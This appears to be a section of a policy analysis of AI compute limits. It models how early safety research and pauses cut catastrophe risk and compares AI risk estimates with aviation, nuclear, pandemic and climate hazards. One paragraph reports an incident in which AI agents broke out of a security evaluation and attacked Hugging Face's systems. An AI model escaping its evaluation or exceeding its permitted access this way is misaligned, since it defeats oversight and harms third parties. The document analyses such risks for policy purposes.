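hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is state risk per month and k(F) is step risk per unit of capability gained. Adding 0.693 to S halves every later hazard, whether it comes from state risk or step risk.

A regulator chooses the three shares to minimise cumulative hazard. It cannot delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce service to customers by more than a set amount. Gan measures service by the square root of the compute customers receive, adjusted for the quality of the models.

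### Where the numbers come from

The main judgements come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example: an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% with regulation, and one year for a rival to catch up. Gan added the equal split between state and step risk and the starting shares of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

The value of σ is based on the assumption that the 40% results from a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share. The cumulative hazard would then be 0.018 during the pause and 0.493 afterwards, down from 1.386. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40%. This requires each month of safety research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

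The AI Futures Project's 40% described a regime in which assessors estimate risk and companies adjust their work to keep it below a ceiling. This differs from such a pause because companies could use safer methods as well as delay. Gan attributes the whole improvement to a year of ordinary safety research, which may make that research look more productive than the group believes it is.

### Results under assumed risks

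In the main result, the company gives safety research more compute early in the takeoff and takes all of the extra compute from customers. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Safety research starts with more than a third of the company's compute, and its share falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Keeping the share constant at 14.8% would take the same amount of service from customers but leave the risk at 58%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later hazard.

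Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Because every capability still arrives on its original date, the fall from 75% to 51% is the effect of moving compute into safety research and does not measure what a compute limit would achieve.

The rules that also cut capability research are closer to such a limit. The table gives the lowest probabilities Gan found with detailed schedules, for different losses of service.

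| Services customers give up | Compute from customers only | Research cuts allowed, customers can use all freed compute after the takeoff | Research cuts allowed, customers cannot use the extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

Slowing research adds almost nothing to the cost of the cheapest package but much more to the cost of the expensive ones. This is partly because, in Gan's valuation of services, customers lose more from each further cut when they have less compute left. Customers also lose less from delay if they could not use the compute that becomes free when the takeoff ends.

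The answer also depends on how companies use their compute now. In Gan's model, slowing research is the cheaper way to fund extra safety work whenever capability research uses more than about 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. If all of that were capability research, the model would favour slowing research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

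Gan also varies the assumed danger.

| Assumed probability at full speed | Probability with early safety research | Percentage points avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 24 |
| 25% | 14% | 11 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

The rule removes about 49% of the cumulative hazard in every row, because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every starting level. The rows therefore show one result under different assumptions and do not confirm one another. Choosing the most realistic row is a matter of judgement, and the surveys of catastrophe risk discussed in "How uncertainty about AI harm compares with other hazards" are consistent with all of them.

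All of these figures also assume that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because AI that is still under control helps to make its successors safe. In one of Gan's tests where the danger continues, a constant rule that costs customers the same 11.5% leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that its compute keeps growing regardless.

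### Early and late pauses

Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings calculates what an extra month of waiting is worth. If development afterwards continues exactly as it would have, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard by approximately

m × A − w

per month, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the state risk per month of waiting. At the start of the scenario this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. The value falls as the takeoff continues, and from about month 16 a pause raises the risk. By then the current model is already dangerous and there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

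A 12-month pause at the start, with all capability compute moved to safety research, lowers the probability from 75% to 15% in this scenario. The AI Futures Project, whose numbers Gan uses, instead argues that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when going too quickly is more dangerous and AI is better able to help with safety research.

Gan tests part of this argument by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. This alone does not change the best date to start a pause. If half of the knowledge gained at the start also becomes useless by the end, the best date moves to month nine. A pause then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones.

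If companies keep adding hardware during a pause, they can also pass through the dangerous levels faster when development resumes, and so spend less time exposed to state risk. According to Gan, an early pause can therefore lower the total hazard even if nobody learns anything. This makes the jump in training compute after a temporary cap look helpful, but only because step risk in the model does not depend on speed. If rushed training runs are more dangerous, for example because developers skip tests, the jump could raise the risk.

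### When faster development lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological development usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A. Cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of development at A) dA

Moving faster through any level reduces the time spent there, and so reduces H, even if the hazard rises for a while. Speed helps if technology eventually becomes safe; otherwise, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Stopping altogether leaves the current hazard in place forever, so a catastrophe eventually happens unless that hazard is zero.

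They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may first rise and then fall as technology advances. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In their model, this protects humanity only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, and if governments act on that change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, the hazard rises with consumption, so faster growth makes each year more dangerous.

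The gain from acceleration can be small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. The hazard in Gan's scenario is much higher and concentrated in a few months, so the time spent in dangerous states matters far more.

The result concerns an acceleration of all technology at once, but a compute limit slows only one part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when protective measures improve on a fixed schedule of their own, speeding up dangerous technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. If safety methods, laws and defences continue to improve while large training runs are delayed, the same reasoning favours the limit. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that several years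 of developing technologies in a safer order could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that speeding up may be a mistake if risk is low today and the coming peak from advanced AI is high. In the simplest model, the height of the peak makes no difference because people have to pass it eventually. The objection holds if time spent before the peak lowers it, as happens with Gan's safety knowledge.

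Step risk further complicates the argument because, if each experiment carries a fixed risk whatever the pace, bringing experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes the speed that minimises risk as "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this speed can be finite if the hazard from experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

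Suppose that doubling the speed of development quadruples the monthly hazard from advancing. Because development takes half as long, total step risk doubles. If v is speed relative to today's and cumulative hazard at today's speed is 1.386, then

H = 1.386 × (w ÷ v + (1 − w) × v)

where w is again the share of state risk at today's speed. If the shares are equal, today's speed is already the safest. If only a quarter is state risk, the safest speed is 58% of today's and lowers the probability from 75% to 70%. Safety knowledge is constant in this example, so any learning during the extra time would favour a slower pace.

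### Races between developers

Gan models a single company that follows whatever rule the regulator sets, but real companies respond to their rivals. Gan describes two recent models that include these responses. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) model a race in which companies choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and also consider what a central planner would choose. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that unfolds continuously, with a safety threshold that the developers do not control.

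An invented example shows why such models matter for the baseline. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, or nothing if a catastrophe occurs. Each can develop AI carefully or quickly. If both choose the same approach, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one develops quickly, it wins 90% of the time.

| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value to each company |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 20% | 40 each |
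| One fast, one careful | 50% | 45 for the fast one, 5 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 75% | 12.5 each |

Each company does better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. They would both be better off if both were careful, and a rule that made them careful would lower that chance by 55 percentage points. An analyst who assumed they would be careful anyway, because it is in their joint interest, would estimate that the rule has no effect on the risk.

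If the rule bound only one company, the risk would fall to 50% in this example. It could also rise, as it did in Gan's two-country model when a ceiling bound only the leader. The outcome depends on how much the unbound developer gains from the other's restraint and how careful it is when it takes the lead.

### How much protection a month of research buys

In all of these models, the effect of slowing down depends on how much safer the world becomes in the extra time. In Gan's model this is σ, the productivity of safety research, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current AI models than with earlier ones, but that does not give a regulator a number to use.

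Gan inferred σ from a judgement about how much regulation would reduce risk, so using σ to estimate the benefit of regulation is partly circular. The illustrative cap shows how large this problem is. The example assumes that today's largest model is at the start of Gan's scenario and that the cap holds capability there for 50 months, the earlier 4.2-year delay with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that no other developer gets ahead, that safety research continues at its usual share, and that the takeoff afterwards happens at its original speed. The table applies Gan's formula for a pause to this case.

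| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's value | Probability of catastrophe with the cap | Percentage points avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 71 |
| 50% | 19% | 56 |
| 25% | 42% | 33 |
| 10% | 63% | 12 |
| 0% | 78% | −3 |

The cap lowers the risk as long as productivity is above about 2% of Gan's value, because waiting at the starting level is assumed to be very safe. The size of the reduction is much less certain. The first row is hard to believe because researchers would have to keep removing 8.3% of the remaining hazard every month for more than four years, mostly by studying models much weaker than the ones that would later be dangerous.

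The estimate also depends on how companies use the compute they cannot put into large training runs. In Gan's model, a pause in which all compute serves customers halves the rate of learning, which corresponds to the second row. Moving the freed research compute to safety would slightly more than double the normal rate. A cap on single runs requires neither use, so companies could instead spend the compute on many smaller capability experiments.

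Choosing a good rule may need less information than estimating its benefit. Gan compared rules with constant compute shares under 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capability, a rule chosen in advance did at most 0.28 percentage points worse than one chosen with full knowledge. But none of these versions had productivity low enough to make slowing research counterproductive. In Gan's main scenario, slowing research becomes counterproductive when productivity is below about 16% of its fitted value, because the extra exposure then outweighs the extra learning.

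Assessors will not be able to estimate σ quickly from experience. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is 79% if the hazard is 0.01 a month and 98% if it is 0.001, so such a record barely distinguishes between risks that differ tenfold. Researchers can measure how well a particular method works, as they did in the earlier study of extra training against attacks on small models. To estimate σ from that, assessors would also have to judge how much each improvement lowers the chance of losing control, and whether it still works on models that do not yet exist.

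## How uncertainty about AI harm compares with other hazards

Estimates of harm from misuse and loss of control both depend on inputs that nobody has measured, such as how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Governments also limit other hazards without exact figures, so a wide range alone is no reason to discard an estimate. But it matters whether the range is wide because accidents are rare or because nobody knows how the harm would happen.

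An estimate of harm deserves more trust if it rests on a record of past events, if someone has checked its causal model against outcomes, if the hazard changes little while people measure it, and if independent estimates agree. Estimates for aircraft failures do well on all four criteria, those for loss of control of AI do badly on all four, and those for most other hazards are somewhere in between.

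### Aircraft and reactors

Aircraft designers have the most evidence. Koessler and colleagues cite a US standard under which each failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

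Engineers cannot confirm a rate as low as one failure per billion hours by observing flights alone. If an event has not happened in n hours, the upper 95% limit on its hourly rate is about 3 ÷ n, so confirming that rate would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead test parts separately, calculate how failures combine and compare the result with the accident record, which grows quickly. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. A 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 14 million to one in 3 million.

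Accident records also reveal errors in safety calculations. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond faster than they did. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

Nuclear engineers have far fewer accidents to learn from and depend more on models. In *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated how often equipment failures and operator errors would damage the reactor core at five American plants. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the average estimate was one in 25,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% interval from roughly one in 150,000 to one in 7,700, a 19-fold range.

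The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is about six times the rate estimated for Surry, so the estimated and observed rates are within a factor of ten of each other. They differ partly because the Surry estimate leaves out earthquakes and floods, Chernobyl had a very different design, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

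Near misses add to this evidence. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded the lid of the reactor vessel almost all the way through. The commission used its model of the plant to estimate that the defect and related faults had created about a 0.6% chance of core damage over a year. Calculations like this make numerical limits on risk workable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

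### Asteroids, pandemics and climate damage

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the global threats from AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The research organisation RAND carried it out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an object about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth every 100 years or so. It puts the interval at 100,000 years for objects of about 300 metres, which could devastate a country, and at 10 million years for those of about 3 kilometres, which would have global effects.

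The estimate of how often 3-kilometre asteroids hit Earth is a good one, even though nobody has seen such an impact. Craters and telescope surveys provide separate evidence, astronomers test their models of orbits every night, and the orbits do not change in response to policy. The frequency of smaller impacts is less certain. After an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, Brown and colleagues estimated that objects tens of metres across might hit ten times as often as other methods had suggested.

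Pandemics have a long record, but the process behind them is changing. Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used four centuries of outbreaks to estimate that the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period. They expect the chance of extreme epidemics to rise as much as threefold in the coming decades, because new diseases are passing from animals to people more often. The historical record provides little information about deliberate attacks. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence on how likely a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen is to cause one.

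For climate change, economists estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO₂* (Rennert et al., 2022) gives a mean of $185, with a 90% range from $44 to $413. The mean falls to $80 if future damage is discounted at 3% a year instead of 2%. The US government's figure rose from $51 in 2021 to $190 in 2023, mainly because its analysts had changed their methods and discount rate.

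The physical part of these models has predicted warming well. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 past projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with observed temperatures. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Estimates of the economic damage from warming are less well supported, because nobody has observed a modern economy in a world four degrees warmer.

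### How AI compares

RAND's assessment gives frequencies for asteroids and supervolcanoes but none for AI. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to base an estimate on. They expect most of the other threats to grow over the next decade, but cannot tell with any confidence how much the risk from AI will change. They also list ways to recover from each of the other five threats. They consider the question of recovery inapplicable to AI because it is too unclear what people would be recovering from.

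They do not make probabilities the centre of their report because the six threats come from such different processes that, in their view, ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. They also doubt that structured surveys of experts can fill the gap when a risk is very new or poorly understood.

The risk of nuclear war is also hard to estimate. Willis and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. Like AI risk, that chance depends on human decisions and can change quickly. In this respect, an AI catastrophe is more like nuclear war than like a reactor accident. One difference is that scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well.

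| Hazard | Record of events | Model checked against outcomes | Stable process | Agreement between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crashes | Large | Yes | Mostly | Good |
| Reactor accidents | Five melted cores | Partly | Mostly | Within about tenfold |
| Asteroid impacts | Craters and small impacts | Yes | Yes | Within about tenfold |
| Natural pandemics | Centuries of outbreaks | Partly | Changing slowly | Moderate |
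| Climate damage | Warming so far | Physics yes, economics partly | Changing slowly | Several-fold differences |
| AI-assisted cybercrime | Reported losses | Hardly | Changing fast | Poor |
| Permanent loss of control of AI | None | No | Changing fast | Very poor |

Cybercrime is the best-measured part of AI harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In mid-2026, the median AI expert on the institute's standing panel expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Within five years, anyone will be able to compare these forecasts with the FBI's total, but that total doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused.

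Incidents in 2026 have begun to provide a record of AI systems acting outside their limits. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Because the attack actually happened, investigators could reconstruct much of it, which isn't possible for a hypothetical takeover.

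To turn such incidents into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many similar agents had run without trouble, and for how long. Airlines count flight-hours, but AI companies do not routinely publish an equivalent. Analysts also cannot do a calculation like the one for Davis-Besse, because nobody has a tested model of how likely a breach like this is to grow into a permanent loss of control.

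Waiting for more data helps less with AI than with aviation. A few years without a loss of control are consistent with very different hazard rates, as in the earlier two-year example. Developers also replace their best models within months, so much of any safety record would cover systems no longer in use.

Company assessments do not yet provide independent estimates either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many developers report marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Baselines differ between companies, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models.

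### Surveys of catastrophe risk

Because there is no record of past AI catastrophes, most published probabilities of one come from surveys. These surveys differ in the event they describe, the period they cover and the people who answer them.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2.1% |
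| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts | The same | 12% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | The same | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts, assuming slow AI progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

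The tournament was the most intensive exercise. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people forecast catastrophes in four stages from June to October 2022, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The two groups still disagreed after months of argument. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The groups also disagreed about which threat was larger. Superforecasters estimated a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and 2.1% for an AI one, while the specialists estimated 8% for nuclear weapons and 12% for AI.

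In one of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts, the median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters were further off, which is a reason to give their low estimates of AI risk less weight. It is a weak reason, because someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about how dangerous it is.

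The AI Impacts surveys have many more respondents but take much less of each person's time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

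AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that researchers consider the risk twice as large.

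A low response rate would bias the result if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Korzekwa and co-authors, in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, found similar response rates across most groups they could compare, but this doesn't show whether people with different opinions responded at similar rates. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because those companies publish less and less in the places AI Impacts sampled from.

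Small changes in wording have large effects on survey answers. In the 2023 survey, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment from AI was 5%, but a second group, asked only about cases caused by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more probable, because it is part of the broader one. In the 2024 survey, the median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. For the automation of every occupation, it was 2098, although the two outcomes sound similar.

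The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered a narrower event, a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

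The difference between these scenarios is the closest the surveys come to an estimate of avoided harm. A catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's 8.3 billion people would kill at least 830 million, so lowering the risk by 8 percentage points by 2100 would mean at least 66 million fewer expected deaths. A compute limit might not lower the risk that much, because it might only delay rapid progress slightly. A world in which AI advances slowly for other reasons may also be safer in ways that don't depend on the pace of AI progress.

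The panel has a short track record, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute also had to revise its first report on the panel because, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, one question had asked participants to predict how others would judge the outcome rather than how likely it was.

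Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups put the chance of such an event by 2031 at about one in six, because they thought that if one happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by then.

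Other surveys give much higher figures for much shorter periods. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions from AI with dangerous weapons capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but respondents who considered one risk at a time may not have noticed what their answers implied together.

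### The dispute over averaging

A natural response to such disagreement is to take the average. In many forecasting contests the average forecast beats most individual ones, because people's errors partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on how much the forecasters have in common. If every forecaster's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n forecasts has standard deviation

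σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

The average of 1,580 forecasts with independent errors would be about 40 times as accurate as one person's forecast. If we assume that the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average would be only 1.4 times as accurate, and adding another million forecasters would not noticeably improve it.

AI researchers read many of the same papers and earlier surveys, so their errors are surely correlated, though nobody knows by how much. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their typical answer was about 10%, the same as the median researcher's in 2024. The paper warns that these judgements are not independent, since the models probably repeat their training data, including the published surveys. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method,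 in which experts answer in several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers between them. Seeing the summary can correct misunderstandings, but it also means that the experts' final answers are no longer independent.

The average also depends on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a talk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question.

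The choice of average matters most when people fall into two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people the institute chose because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. For comparison, the top of the range for core damage at Surry is 19 times the bottom, and the top of the range for the social cost of carbon is nine times the bottom.

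The two estimates can be averaged in at least two ways, though neither shows which group is right. The ordinary average is about 10%, which is the right answer for someone who thinks each group equally likely to have the correct probability. But it hardly depends on the sceptics' estimate, and would still be about 10% if they had given one in a billion. The geometric mean of the odds, which treats a tenfold disagreement the same in both directions, gives 1.7%, almost six times less. However, one participant with an extremely low estimate can pull it down a long way.

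The concerned group and the sceptics looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together, but they expected the best one to close only about 5% of the gap. When the question covered a thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and what counts as an existential catastrophe, which averaging their answers for 2100 would hide.

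Some critics object to putting numbers on the risk of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is hard to prove wrong, because survival is the likely outcome even if the estimate is correct. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% reasonable but concedes that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A government that declines to estimate the probability must still decide whether to adopt a limit, and if it rejects a costly one, it acts as if the probability were low.

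An analyst can calculate the avoided harm separately for each group instead of choosing which average to use. A limit that halved the chance of catastrophe would avoid 10 percentage points of risk on the concerned group's view and 0.06 on the sceptics'. A single average would hide both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, which each made up about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

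### Heavy tails

Even if people agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, they could still disagree about how bad it would be. For some hazards, the size of a typical event is a good guide to the average. Other hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the average.

A common model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest event that counts, the chance that an event is larger than x is

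P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

The constant a sets how quickly large events become rare. With a at 2, an event ten times the minimum size or more is one in 100, and with a at 1 it is one in 10. The average size is

mean = m × a ÷ (a − 1)

when a is above 1. It is twice the minimum if a is 2 and 11 times the minimum if a is 1.1. If a is 1 or below, the average is infinite, because larger events do not become rare fast enough to offset their size.

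The table applies the formula to an imagined epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people and at most 8.3 billion, the world's whole population.

| a | Mean deaths without a maximum | Mean deaths with the maximum | Share of expected deaths from epidemics that kill over 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.2% or less |
| 1.5 | 300,000 | 299,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 million | 778,000 | 29% |
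| 1 | Infinite | 1.2 million | 44% |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 58 million | 95% |

When a is 1.1, only one epidemic in 2,000 kills more than 100 million people, yet such epidemics account for 29% of the expected deaths. Half the epidemics kill fewer than 190,000, so someone who estimated the average from a few of them would probably put it far too low.

The earlier bioterrorism estimate implied about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 14 times the minimum in the survey of biology experts. To give that result in this model, *a* would have to be about 0.98. Such a heavy tail is not absurd for infectious disease. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if it had no maximum.

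Estimating the tail exponent a precisely takes many events. The standard error of an estimate from n events is about a ÷ √n. With 20 events and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the uncapped average could be anything from 2.7 times the minimum to infinity. For AI catastrophes there are no events from which to estimate a, so analysts have to assume a value, and their result depends largely on that assumption.

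### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Economists have debated for years how the small chance of catastrophic warming should affect climate policy. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, however unlikely they are.

Weitzman begins with the limited data scientists have for estimating how much the climate will warm, which leaves them unsure about both the average and the spread of possible outcomes. An analyst who allows for uncertainty about the spread gets a distribution with a heavier tail than a normal bell curve. Weitzman then adds the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In a disaster, the value of that dollar rises without limit as people are left with almost nothing.

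The table shows how the two assumptions interact. Its probabilities are invented. It assumes that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level. The last two columns multiply that value by the probability.

| Consumption left after the disaster | Value of an extra dollar, relative to today | Probability, heavy tail | Probability, thin tail | Contribution, heavy tail | Contribution, thin tail |
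|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 100 | 0.001 |

The analyst can ignore the worst cases if the tail is thin, but with the heavy tail each worse case adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Society would then be willing to give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

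Weitzman did not conclude that governments should spend without limit. In practice an analyst has to set some maximum on the loss, for instance by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. Weitzman argued that the result of the analysis then depends mostly on this maximum and on the shape of the tail, about which little is known, and much less on the discount rates and ordinary damage that most studies discuss. He roughly estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases carried about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

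William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considered the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a minute chance of ruin. People do not do this for asteroids, for example.

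Nordhaus also asked what would have to go wrong for a climate catastrophe to happen. In his model, one occurred only if the climate was highly sensitive to greenhouse gases, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments kept failing to act as the evidence came in. If people can learn and change course in time, the worst outcomes become much less likely.

Weitzman replied in the same journal that limiting losses makes the expected loss finite, but that different reasonable limits still give very different results. Later research has partly supported Nordhaus on learning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, and Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of global warming below 1%.

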